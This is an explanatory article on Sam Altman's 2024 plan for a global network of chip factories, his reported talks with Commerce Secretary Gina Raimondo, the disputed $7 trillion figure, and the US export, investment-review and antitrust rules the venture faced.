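# Sam Altman's 2024 talks with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about his chip factory plan

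## The chip factory plan and what it would have cost

In early 2024 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, met US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about his plan for a worldwide network of new chip factories, to be built partly with money from the Gulf states. The plan did not go ahead in that form. By September Altman had scaled it back from trillions of dollars to hundreds of billions and was offering to help build data centers in the United States first, according to nine people who spoke to the New York Times. The Oman Observer also ran the Times story, as *Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024).

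Newspapers called the plan a chip venture, and most of their reporting on it came from anonymous sources. This matters most for the reported cost of $5 trillion to $7 trillion, which made the plan famous and which OpenAI disputes more than any other part of the story.

### Who designs AI chips and who makes them

Most AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia. Nvidia has them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The biggest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. In *Sam Altman's wish on a $7 trillion star*, Nover cited an estimate that Nvidia would have 85% of the market for generative AI chips within a year, and put the price of its H100 chip at about $40,000. AMD and Intel sell rival designs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own chips but also usually pay outside companies to make them, as Ludlow,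 Bass and colleagues reported in the Bloomberg story *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips factories* (2024).

They do so because a fab, or chip factory, costs so much. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion* put the cost of a leading-edge fab in early 2024 at $20 billion to $30 billion and rising. The Times story in the Oman Observer put the top of the range at $43 billion. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel build leading-edge fabs on any significant scale.

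The U.S. government had begun subsidizing domestic fabs through the CHIPS Act of 2022, which gave Raimondo's department about $52 billion to distribute, including $39 billion for manufacturing. At the prices above, $39 billion would buy one or two fabs, so the subsidies can only supplement what chipmakers spend themselves. Intel, for instance, had committed $20 billion to new factories in Ohio and was seeking a share of the money. By February 21, 2024, the department had awarded less than $2 billion, the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2024).

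Shortages of Nvidia's best GPUs had limited the scale of OpenAI's training and made it harder to keep up with ChatGPT requests, Data Center Dynamics reported, and Nvidia charged a huge premium. Sources told Ludlow and colleagues that Altman also feared there would not be enough chips to run AI everywhere as it spread, and that he thought the industry had to start building at once to have enough near the end of the decade. Some production forecasts of the time did fall short of projected demand.

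### From Tigris to a network of fabs

The chip venture started out smaller. In October 2023 Altman toured the Middle East and pitched investors on custom chips for training AI models, according to a New York Times report summarized by Silicon UK. The project was code-named Tigris. According to Bloomberg's sources in Fortune's *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East for a new chip venture* (2023), the startup would build tensor processing units (TPUs), chips specialized for heavy AI workloads, to undercut Nvidia and lower OpenAI's running costs. Altman talked to SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, and to two state-owned investment funds, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. He wanted tens of billions of dollars, though that sum also covered a separate hardware device he was developing with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief.

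In November 2023, Data Center Dynamics reported that OpenAI had hired the former lead of Google's TPU chip as its head of hardware. It was unclear whether OpenAI would have had much of a part in Tigris.

On November 17, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fortune reported that his ambitions and side ventures had complicated an already strained relationship with the directors, but this doesn't show that the chip venture got him fired. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or anything in the company's finances or safety practices. Employees and investors revolted, Altman was back within a week, and he took up the chip project again.

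Ludlow and colleagues reported that by January 2024 Altman wanted to use the money for a global network of chip factories, in partnership with the top chipmakers. He had held talks with SoftBank and with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that was already an OpenAI partner. The G42 talks alone had centered on $8 billion to $10 billion, though the reporters could not establish whether they were continuing. Two people said Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was interested.

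The Financial Times reported much the same story, which The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI's Sam Altman in talks with Middle East backers over chip venture* (2024). The article also named Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and brother of its president. He chairs G42, whose Chinese connections were already worrying members of Congress, and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund with $800 billion. The chip venture was eventually called ChipCo, according to The New Yorker.

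### Who would pay, build and buy

The Wall Street Journal described the proposed structure on February 8, 2024, again citing unnamed sources, and other outlets summarized its report. Investors, chiefly in the Middle East, would provide the money, some of which might be debt. The venture would use it to pay TSMC to build dozens of fabs within a few years and to operate them, according to Daily Sabah. Other companies would run the power plants for the fabs. OpenAI would commit in advance to being a significant customer, and the fabs would also sell to others, according to Tom's Hardware.

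OpenAI's commitment to buy chips mattered because a fab earns back its cost only if it runs near capacity for years, and a chipmaker that builds ahead of its orders bears that risk alone. Under Altman's plan, investors would pay for construction and OpenAI would guarantee some of the demand. It was unclear how much OpenAI could guarantee, since in 2024 it was taking in a little over $3 billion a year and spending about $7 billion. It had yet to raise or earn the money for the chips it was promising to buy.

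The new structure also changed Nvidia's role. Tigris was supposed to compete with Nvidia, and in January the Financial Times still described a venture that would develop its own chips and reduce OpenAI's reliance on Nvidia. In the version the New York Times later reported, cheaper and more plentiful manufacturing at TSMC would let Nvidia produce more chips, which OpenAI and others would put into new data centers.

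The Financial Times could not establish whether the venture would be a subsidiary of OpenAI or a separate company. Accounts of the location differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure*, summarizing the Journal, said the fabs would preferably be built in the United States. The Times story in the Oman Observer described factories and data centers across the globe, including in the Middle East, where the UAE was attractive for its spare electricity. In September 2024, the Times reporters still found it unclear who would pay, who would receive the money and what they would build.

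### The disputed trillions

The Journal reported that the project could require $5 trillion to $7 trillion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Reportedly Pitches $7 Trillion AI Funding Project* and a CNBC story that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted both attribute that range to one person, though some outlets attributed it to "people familiar" with the talks. CNBC could not confirm the range. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Journal of "productive discussions" about chips, energy and data centers but did not give a figure.

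A week later, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information published a rebuttal headlined "No, Sam Altman Isn't Raising Trillions of Dollars For Chips". She reported that Altman had used the $7 trillion figure in private, but as the total that everyone taking part would have to invest over a period of years, covering chip making as well as land and power for data centers.

Altman never quite settled the question of the $7 trillion figure. On X he wrote that the world needed more fabs, energy and data centers than anyone was planning, and he told critics they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write newsletters about why the effort would fail, as Daniel reported in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (2024). On February 21, on stage with Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, he said there was a "kernel of truth" in the story, because the world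 would need far more computing power for AI, but added, "We are not in a place where we have numbers yet." At the same event he attributed the figure to an anonymous source, according to Fierce Sensors' *OpenAI CEO Altman again invokes need for oversight of AI*. In March he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had never said OpenAI was raising $7 trillion, and that his joke about raising $8 trillion was a response to misinformation.

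These denials rule out only a $7 trillion fundraising round, which Palazzolo had already ruled out. They leave open whether Altman had used the number for something else. In September the New York Times reported, citing two people briefed on the conversation, that he had told TSMC executives it would take $7 trillion and many years to build 36 fabs and additional data centers. He was visiting the company's headquarters soon after he began raising money. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, went further than Altman had: "We are not, nor have we ever been considering multitrillion-dollar projects." She added that total worldwide spending on AI infrastructure could reach trillions over several decades, and that OpenAI was exploring something in the hundreds of billions.

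By the Times figures, 36 fabs would cost about $1.5 trillion at $43 billion each, the top of the range. At the $20 billion to $30 billion each that Tom's Hardware gave, they would cost roughly $0.7 trillion to $1.1 trillion. Even at the highest price, about $5.5 trillion of the $7 trillion would have to go to something other than fabs, enough for more than fifty of the $100 billion data centers that OpenAI was proposing by September 2024. The Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon estimated for Quartz that the full $7 trillion would buy more than 200 fabs at $30 billion each, but in every account of his pitch, Altman talked about dozens.

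So $7 trillion makes sense only as a total for fabs, data centers and power together, which is what Palazzolo reported. Her version also fits best with the TSMC account, where the figure covers data centers too. That account is harder to reconcile with Bourgeois's statement, unless "considering" a project means planning to pay for it oneself. None of this proves that Altman said $7 trillion to anyone, and the few people who say he did are all anonymous.

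The world's chipmakers sold $527 billion of chips in 2023, so $7 trillion is about 13 times the industry's yearly sales. The investment would take many years, but even spread over ten, it would come to $700 billion a year, a third more than all the chips sold in 2023. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority's entire assets would cover about a ninth of the total.

Axios' *What Sam Altman's chimerical trillions say about AI hype* (2024) called such numbers preposterous and calculated that $7 trillion was 219 times what TSMC had spent on plant and equipment in 2023. Borrowing it at 4% would cost $280 billion a year in interest, ten times TSMC's profit. That calculation assumes somebody borrows the whole sum, so the objection is much weaker if many companies spend the money over many years. The physical objections are stronger. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School told Quartz that 100 or 200 fabs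 would require new steel mills and concrete plants, and that suppliers could need decades to deliver enough of the ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. A shortage of trained workers had already delayed TSMC's plants in Arizona. Building 36 fabs would run into the same shortages on a smaller scale.

### TSMC's reaction

TSMC would have had to build and run the fabs, but its executives did not believe in the plan. They thought it was ridiculous and nicknamed Altman the "podcasting bro", according to one anonymous source who spoke to the New York Times. When asked about Altman's plans at TSMC's shareholder meeting in June 2024, the company's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said publicly that Altman was "too aggressive for me to believe", according to Tom's Hardware's *New TSMC chairman CC Wei brands OpenAI's Sam Altman 'too aggressive'* (2024). TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had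 earlier said that customers had asked for three, five or ten fabs, and that he could hardly believe the request for ten. TechPowerUp noted that he did not name the customers.

TSMC turned down the proposal for about three dozen fabs because it feared it could not keep them at least 80% busy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's chip plans were 'too aggressive' for TSMC*. TSMC's projections did not show enough orders for more than 30 new fabs.

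Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had related doubts. He expected the world to build $1 trillion of data centers within four or five years, but he told an audience in Dubai that because chips keep getting faster, one cannot estimate future needs by multiplying the number of today's machines. Altman expected falling costs to increase demand. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the phone market fills up because most people want only one phone, whereas computing power is more like energy because people find more uses for it as it gets cheaper. If he was right, the fabs would still have enough work as chip designs improved. But he was asking TSMC to build factories based on that forecast, and TSMC had not seen comparable demand in its orders. In September 2024 its spokesman, Will Moss, said that the company was open to discussing expansion but had no new investment plans to disclose.

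## What was reported and said publicly about the talks in early 2024

Altman needed Washington's support as well as TSMC's, and his first reported contacts there were with Congress. By January 25, 2024, the Washington Post had reported, citing anonymous sources, that he had met privately with several members to discuss where and how to build new fabs, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI CEO Altman consulting with Congress on adding chip factories* (2024). One source familiar with the discussions said Altman hoped to raise "billions or even trillions of dollars", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Altman discussed chip-making venture with members of Congress*. This mention of trillions came two weeks before the Wall Street Journal published its disputed figure.

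### What unnamed sources told reporters

On February 8 the Journal reported that Altman had also met Raimondo to discuss the chip venture. The Decoder's summary of the story gave no date for the meeting, and neither Bloomberg nor the Post gave one later. If the Journal was right, the two had met by February 8, possibly weeks earlier.

Bloomberg published a fuller account on February 16, which TechCentral also ran. It reported that Altman had been meeting potential investors and partners in the United States, the Middle East and Asia over the previous few weeks. He had told some of them that he could not go ahead without approval from Washington, where the plan risked raising national security and antitrust concerns. He had met Raimondo and was trying to arrange meetings with other officials. Commerce Department officials had discussed OpenAI's Middle East ambitions among themselves. One person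 cited in the account said Altman thought it essential to work with the government on the venture's approvals, timing and structure.

The remark about a green light is easier to believe than the account of the department's internal discussions. The people Altman was pitching could have heard the remark from him, and several of Bloomberg's sources seem to have known about it. Only officials and the people they confided in would know about the internal discussions, and Bloomberg did not report which officials took part or what they concluded. Still, it would have been odd for officials not to discuss the subject, since their department licenses exports of advanced chips to the Gulf.

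Bloomberg credited the Journal with reporting the Raimondo meeting first, but also cited its own sources. The same person may have talked to both newsrooms. Reuters only relayed Bloomberg's story. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters, and the Commerce Department declined to comment on "individual conversations".

No report describes which version of the plan Altman presented to Raimondo. Bloomberg's sources said he was still deciding between a smaller effort in lower-level chips and software and a massive overhaul of the world's chip manufacturing. Two of them said he had recently begun to consider adding green energy for the factories, which would raise the price further. A cabinet secretary would presumably react quite differently to the small version than to the large one.

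In May the Post reported that Altman and Raimondo were on a text message thread, citing four of the more than two dozen investors, executives and officials it had interviewed. The Sun Journal also carried the story. Four sources is a lot for such a small detail, so the thread probably existed. But the Post did not report when it began, who else was on it or what anyone wrote. Raimondo's department was also working on AI safety and export controls, so the messages may have had little to do with fabs.

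By then, the Post's sources also described the project differently. They said Altman had made at least four trips to the UAE to raise money for a company known internally as InfraCo, for which he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars. The company might buy large amounts of chips, land and power for a new type of data center built for AI, and it would serve customers besides OpenAI. The texts could therefore have been about a rather different venture from the one Altman had brought to Raimondo by early February.

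According to the Post, Altman and other technology executives took cues from US officials, who warned them to protect their technology when dealing with Emirati partners. One person familiar with Altman's plans said the executives had at first gone into the region "in a tiptoeing way". Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the AI chip company Cerebras, said on the record that his staff got the go-ahead from the Commerce Department before his first trip to the UAE in 2023. If Cerebras was checking with the department before dealing with the Gulf, the anonymous accounts of Altman doing the same are easier to believe.

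The administration would already have known about OpenAI's interest in the Gulf. The Post reported that in June 2023 the White House had invited executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google to meet Sheikh Tahnoun, G42's chairman. He told them that the UAE was open to working with American AI companies, which could displace the Chinese ones already there.

### What OpenAI, the department and Raimondo said on the record

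OpenAI did not mention Raimondo in its public statement. It repeated to Bloomberg the line about "productive discussions" that it had given the Journal a week earlier, and promised to "continue to keep the US government informed given the importance to national priorities". The word "continue" implies that the company was already talking to people in the government, possibly Raimondo or the members of Congress Altman had met in January.

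The Commerce Department's spokesman told Bloomberg that Raimondo met a wide range of industry leaders and that the department did not disclose details of individual conversations. He did not deny that she had met Altman. The Treasury, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which might all have had a say over the venture, declined to comment.

On February 21, Raimondo was more forthcoming than her spokesman had been five days earlier. Speaking by video at an Intel event in San Jose, where Gelsinger was courting customers for Intel's foundry business, she said that she had been talking to Altman. This is the best evidence that the two were in contact, because Raimondo said so herself in public.

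News reports quote Raimondo slightly differently. In Bloomberg's version, which the Taipei Times (2024) printed, she said "When I talk to him or other customers in the industry" and called the volume of chips "that they project they need" mind-boggling. Liedtke (2024), in the Associated Press story *Sam Altman, Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger blown away by AI boom*, quotes the second phrase as "they say they need" and paraphrases the first as "recent discussions with Altman and other executives".

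Intel posted the recording without a transcript, and Raimondo's part begins 16 minutes and 45 seconds in, according to TechPowerUp's *US Commerce Chief* (2024). The recording would show which version is exact, but it matters little whether the customers "say" or "project". Liedtke's omission of "When I talk to him" matters more, because the phrase suggests that Raimondo had spoken to Altman more than once, whereas the "recent discussions" in Liedtke's paraphrase could be one conversation each with several executives.

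Neither version confirms the Journal's report that Altman and Raimondo met about the chip venture. Raimondo described Altman as a customer who would need a great many chips. She is not quoted on his plan to build factories, on Gulf money or on any request for approval. The claim that they discussed the venture itself still depends on anonymous sources. One can infer from her remarks that Altman probably mentioned it, because he was trying to finance dozens of fabs when they talked about chip demand.

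Raimondo also had a reason to stress how large the demand was. Gelsinger had asked her, half joking, whether a second CHIPS Act was coming, while Intel was negotiating for more than $10 billion in grants and loans under the first. She answered that she was "out of breath running as fast as I can implementing CHIPS One". She then said she suspected that the country would need continued investment, "whether you call it 'CHIPS Two' or something else", if it wanted to lead the world. Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls for funds beyond CHIPS Act for new fabs* gives that sentence in a different order, so evidently not every reporter quoted her word for word. In either version, she was arguing for more public money for chip making in general, and she did not offer any to Altman.

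Raimondo gave a longer speech on the CHIPS Act on February 26 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The transcript, CSIS's *Secretary Raimondo* (2024), does not mention Altman or OpenAI. She listed the big American customers for leading-edge chips as Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

The speech helps explain why Altman's projections would have interested her. She called AI a "gamechanger" in the demand for leading-edge chips and said training a single large language model took tens of thousands of them. The United States made none of these chips, but she expected it to make about 20% of the world's leading-edge logic chips, the kind that do the computing, by 2030.

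Raimondo was also more guarded about new money than she had been at Intel's event. Asked whether the existing funds were enough, she said they were enough for the 20% goal, though the country might well need a "CHIPS II" later. Leading-edge chipmakers had asked for more than $70 billion, against the roughly $28 billion she planned to give them, and she was turning away projects that would not be running by 2030. Any new venture would have faced heavy competition for a subsidy, though there is no report that Altman asked her for one.

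### Calendars and lobbying reports

Raimondo's daily calendars could show when she first met with Altman. The US Department of Commerce's *FOIA Library*, a web page for documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, lists them for every month from March 2021 to August 2024. Neither Bloomberg nor the Post cited the calendars.

Her earlier calendars were detailed enough to settle this kind of question. The American Prospect used those from her first seven months in office to count 230 chief executives, other top executives and trade groups that she had met or addressed, an average of more than one meeting a day. The calendars showed that she had met Tim Cook of Apple six times and Satya Nadella of Microsoft twice. These numbers support the spokesman's remark about a wide array of industry leaders, and they mean that a meeting with Altman would not in itself have been a sign of special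 favor.

The later calendars may be less useful because the department posted both daily and "detailed" calendars for March to August 2021, but only daily ones from September 2021. The files are also hard to search. The US Department of Commerce's *Secretary Raimondo's January 2023 Daily Calendar* (2024), a redacted copy, has almost no machine-readable text, so a text search would miss names and someone would have to read the pages by eye. A calendar might also leave out phone calls and would almost certainly leave out texts.

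Lobbying reports are a less promising source, because few chief executives would spend anywhere near enough time lobbying to count as lobbyists under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The act requires companies that employ lobbyists to file a report every quarter. A chief executive who tries to influence a cabinet secretary on a regulation, a subsidy program or a license is making a lobbying contact. But he counts as a lobbyist himself only if he makes more than one such contact and spends at least 20% of his working time for the company on lobbying over a three-month period.

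If Altman stayed below 20%, OpenAI had to include the cost of his lobbying in its total, but it did not have to name him. His visit also did not require OpenAI to list the Commerce Department, since the list covers only agencies that the company's lobbyists contacted. If he went above 20%, OpenAI had to name him and list the department, but it still did not have to report the date of a meeting or the name of the official.

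The act also exempts some contacts, including requests for a meeting, if the person asking does not also try to influence the official, and written answers to an official's request for specific information. If Raimondo had texted Altman to ask how many chips OpenAI expected to need, his reply would probably have been exempt, but a request that she back the chip venture would not have been.

OpenAI disclosed $340,000 of federal lobbying for the first quarter of 2024, a 30% increase, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024). Business Insider put the total at $530,000 by adding payments to outside firms, including $80,000 to Akin Gump. That may count some money twice, because a company's own figure is supposed to include what it pays outside lobbyists. Both totals were small compared with the $2.88 million that Apple spent that quarter.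 They cover all of OpenAI's lobbying, so they do not show whether any of the money went toward the chip venture.

Later that year, the White House did publicly name both Altman and Raimondo among those at a September 12 meeting on AI infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Nvidia Discuss AI Infrastructure Needs With Biden Team* (2024).

### The claims by date

Each date below is when the claim became public. "Confirmed" means that a participant said it openly or that it comes from an official filing.

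| Date (2024) | Claim | Source | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 25 | Altman discussed building fabs with members of Congress | Washington Post, unnamed sources, via Washington Examiner | No |
| February 8 | Altman met Raimondo about the chip venture | Wall Street Journal, via The Decoder | In part: Raimondo later confirmed talks with him, but not that they covered the venture |
| February 16 | Altman told investors that he could not proceed without Washington's approval | Bloomberg, unnamed sources, via TechCentral | No |
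| February 16 | Altman was seeking meetings with other officials | Bloomberg, unnamed sources, via TechCentral | No |
| February 16 | Commerce officials discussed OpenAI's Middle East ambitions internally | Bloomberg, via TechCentral | No; the department would not describe conversations |
| February 16 | OpenAI would "continue" to keep the government informed | OpenAI statement, via TechCentral | Yes, but it named no official |
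| February 21 | Raimondo had talked with Altman and found the projected demand for chips "mind-boggling" | Raimondo at Intel's event, via Taipei Times and Liedtke | Yes; the exact wording varies |
| February 21 | The country would probably need a second CHIPS Act or something like it | Raimondo at Intel's event, via Taipei Times and Fierce Sensors | Yes, as her opinion; she did not link it to Altman's plan |
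| April 26 | OpenAI spent $340,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter | OpenAI's disclosure, via Bloomberg Law | Yes; the total does not show any contact with Raimondo |
| May | Altman and Raimondo were on a text message thread | Washington Post, four unnamed sources, via Sun Journal | No |
| No date reported | The day of their first meeting | None | Unknown |

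## Why the plan needed Washington's consent, and the objections to it

Altman told investors that he needed Washington's approval, but no US law required approval for the chip venture as a whole. The approvals he needed depended on which company took the money, where the fabs were located and which posts he held. Bloomberg's account in TechCentral listed four possible obstacles: a national security review of the Gulf money, export licenses, antitrust law and the conditions on CHIPS Act subsidies. Raimondo's department ran the licensing and the subsidies. It had only one seat on the Treasury-chaired committee that reviews foreign investment, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforced antitrust law.

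### Gulf money and CFIUS

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews deals for national security risks, and the president can block a deal on its advice. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) allows CFIUS to review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of a US business. CFIUS can also review some smaller stakes if the business handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data and the investor gets inside information, certain rights or a part in major decisions.

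Whether the main review applies therefore depends largely on who receives the money. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions that are covered control transactions* gives examples. A foreign investor that builds a new plant in the United States through its own new subsidiary has not acquired a US business, so the main review does not apply. The review does apply if the same investor takes control of an American startup that has incorporated, hired staff and begun looking for funding. It also applies to a joint venture if the American partner contributes a business, such as a unit with its own intellectual property, that the foreign partner could then control, even if the venture will manufacture abroad.

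Whether CFIUS could have reviewed Altman's plan depended on how the deal was structured. He was considering a new company that would issue its own shares. If that company was American and already operating when a UAE fund bought control of it, CFIUS could have reviewed the purchase. If the fund paid TSMC directly for a new plant, CFIUS might have had nothing to review. A stake of 10% or less is exempt from the control rules if the investor is purely passive, but a fund investing tens of billions of dollars would probably want some say in the company. Even a 4% stake is reviewable if it comes with the right to observe board meetings at a company that makes critical technology.

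Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory declarations* generally requires a state-owned fund to file at least 30 days before it completes the purchase of a "substantial interest" in a sensitive business, meaning 25% or more of the votes. Filing is usually also compulsory for a smaller reviewable stake if exporting the company's technology to the investor would require a license. Advanced AI chips had needed a license for the UAE since late 2023, so an Emirati fund could hardly have taken an active stake in an American designer of such chips without filing.

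CFIUS had already intervened at a chip company that Altman backed. Rain Neuromorphics, a Silicon Valley startup designing AI chips that mimic the brain, raised $25 million in 2022. Prosperity7, a venture capital firm backed by the oil company Saudi Aramco, was a lead investor. According to a Reuters story in the 21st Century Chronicle, Bloomberg later reported that Prosperity7 had sold its shares after CFIUS told it to unwind the deal. Bloomberg cited anonymous sources, and the Treasury would not comment on individual deals.

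Rain's entire funding round was less than a thousandth of the price of a $30 billion fab, so Altman knew that even small Gulf investments in chips could run into trouble. But the Rain case does not show that CFIUS would have stopped the chip venture. CFIUS's reasons are not public, the money was Saudi, and Rain was an existing American company with its own designs. CFIUS also cleared G42's investment in Cerebras in March 2025, under a different president. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by the Senate Banking Democrats, criticizes that decision because of G42's Chinese ties.

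### Licenses for chips and tools

Of the plan's obstacles, Raimondo had the most direct control over export licensing, because the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues the licenses, is part of her department. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect that November and required a license to send advanced AI chips to several groups of countries, out of concern that buyers there would pass them on to China. The UAE was in one of these groups, made up of countries that raise concerns about missile technology, until July 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

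Under the rule, the bureau was to presume approval for shipments to the UAE unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country such as China. G42 is based in Abu Dhabi, so the presumption was in its favor, but officials could still refuse a license if they thought the risk was too high.

The rule also covered the technology for making the chips, deliveries within a country and some chips made abroad with American technology. A fab in Abu Dhabi would therefore probably have needed one license to receive the technology for making Nvidia's best chips and another to deliver the finished chips to a nearby data center.

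An export control older than the October 2023 rules required a license to send extreme ultraviolet scanners to the UAE. These scanners print the circuits and are the most important machines in a leading-edge fab. An exception let many other tools under that control go to the UAE without a license, but it left out scanners. Bloomberg reported that the October 2023 rules also required licenses for some chip-making equipment sent to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. This is only partly right, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) applied the new tool controls only to Macau and arms-embargoed countries, which do not include the UAE.

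ASML, the only company that makes these scanners, is Dutch. The US requirement would apply to its machines only if they contained enough American parts or technology, and the Dutch government would also have to agree to the export. Raimondo could therefore have made a leading-edge fab in Abu Dhabi very difficult to build, but her approval would not have guaranteed it.

### Antitrust and the CHIPS Act

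US law bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two directly competing companies, an arrangement called an interlocking directorate. The Biden administration was enforcing this ban more strictly, and Bloomberg reported that Altman's idea of a separate company might raise the issue. In the version the Wall Street Journal described, Altman could probably have run both companies, because OpenAI sold AI models and the new company would manufacture chips. Tigris was riskier because OpenAI might have ended up designing chips in competition with Altman's startup. Even then, he could have solved the problem by giving up one of the jobs.

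Bloomberg also raised the possibility that the new company would make chips only for OpenAI. It would then be a supplier rather than a competitor, so the ban on interlocking directorates would hardly matter. The antitrust agencies might instead ask whether OpenAI was shutting its rivals out of scarce chips. This objection seems weak because new fabs add to the world's supply. Rivals would be worse off only if the fabs drew engineers and machines away from existing production. The Journal and the Washington Post, however, both described a venture with other customers.

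The CHIPS Act conditions, which Bloomberg said included limits on stock buybacks and on investing in China, applied only to companies that took the money. Altman could have avoided both limits by building without a subsidy, but the likely builders, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, were all waiting for awards. The China limit would not have stopped them from building in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department had more reason to worry about competition for scarce workers. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether Altman's plan would complement the subsidy program or compete with it.

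### The same fab in Abu Dhabi and in Arizona

Suppose that a UAE state fund has $30 billion for one leading-edge fab, which TSMC will run, and can build it in either place. Under the rules of early 2024, it would have faced these reviews:

| Review | Who decides | Fab in Abu Dhabi | Fab in Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS | Treasury-led committee; the president can block a deal | Probably none if the fund and TSMC deal directly; yes if an American partner puts in a business that the fund could control | Probably no control review for a new subsidiary of the fund, though a separate review of the land is possible; yes if the fund buys control of an existing US company |
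| Export license for the most advanced scanners | Commerce, if US rules reach the machine; also the Dutch government | Yes | No US license; Dutch approval may still apply |
| Export license for AI chips and the technology to make them | Commerce | Yes, for the technology and for chips that stay in the UAE | No, for production and use in the United States; yes, for chips sent to the UAE |
| Interlocking directorate | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission | Only if Altman is a director or officer of two competing companies | Same |
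| CHIPS Act conditions | Commerce | None, because the money is for US plants | Only if the fab gets a subsidy |

Building the fab in Arizona would remove most of the licensing, but CFIUS could still review the Gulf investors in Altman's American startup, wherever it built. The UAE would also need licenses to use the Arizona chips in data centers at home, and supplying those data centers was a large part of what the plan offered it.

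Altman also had practical reasons to seek Washington's consent early, even where the law did not require it. TSMC wanted a subsidy, and Nvidia needed licenses to sell in the Gulf. Neither was likely to join a project that the Commerce Department openly opposed.

### The security objection

The objection to Gulf involvement starts from G42's record in China. Rep. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican and then chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, set it out in a letter to Raimondo dated January 3, 2024, about five weeks before the Journal reported her meeting with Altman. He wrote that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. He also alleged that its chief executive, Peng Xiao, ran or was affiliated with a network of Emirati and Chinese companies developing technology with civilian and military uses. G42,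 he wrote, had active relationships with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and the genetics company BGI, both of which Washington had blacklisted.

Gallagher asked Raimondo to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List, the department's export blacklist. A listing would normally have meant much stricter treatment than the presumption of approval G42 had. He asked her to explain by February 2 any decision not to list a company. His committee's public summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), named OpenAI among the American companies whose dealings with G42 exposed their technology to Chinese theft. Raimondo had this formal warning about OpenAI's partner at about the time Altman came to see her.

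In his letter, Gallagher made an accusation and asked for an investigation. He relied partly on press reports and partly on documents that the committee had reviewed but did not attach. Some of the ties are not in doubt, though. The Post story in the Sun Journal reported that G42 had built its business through many partnerships with Chinese companies, and that telecommunications networks and data centers in the UAE largely used Huawei technology.

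It's harder to show that chips or know-how would have reached China, because the evidence shows only how they could have. A buyer could resell chips, or a Chinese company could rent computing power in a Gulf data center without obtaining the chips themselves. Researchers could also pass on what they learned. Sihao Huang of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, told the New York Times that some Emirati universities had worked with Chinese universities linked to the military, according to the story in the Oman Observer.

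A more serious allegation against G42 became public only in October 2025. The Senate Banking Democrats, citing the Financial Times, wrote that US intelligence had reportedly caught the company providing American technology that China used to improve its missiles. The allegation comes from anonymous officials, but if it's true, Gallagher's fears were justified.

A fab would also have posed a different risk from a data center. An operator can cut off a Chinese customer's access to a data center, but engineers who have learned to make leading-edge chips keep that knowledge when they leave. TSMC would have run the plant, which would have helped protect its methods, but the plant would still have needed a large local workforce.

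Even if nothing leaked to China, the United States would have come to depend on an autocracy for part of its chip supply. G42 would have been hard to treat as an ordinary business partner because its chairman was the UAE's national security adviser. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, an AI security researcher at the École Polytechnique in France, pointed out to the Post that the UAE had used spyware to hack phones, and warned that AI could serve the same purpose. His warning applies more to data centers and models than to fabs.

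The objection is therefore strongest against fabs and data centers in the UAE and against G42 as a partner. It is much weaker against a passive Emirati investment in an Arizona fab, which would not make it easier for China to get the technology.

### The case for building in the United States

Jimmy Goodrich argued for American fabs in CSIS's *Silicon Valley Should Carefully Assess Its AI and Semiconductor Dealings*. He shared the worry about China, noting that an Abu Dhabi research institute that had bought thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips had also discussed collaborating with visiting Chinese government researchers. He also had economic objections. Chipmakers were already expanding, and the whole supply chain, from factories to memory and packaging, has to grow together. A rushed effort to build a second chip industry would take skilled people from companies already short of them, and if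 it succeeded, it could produce a glut.

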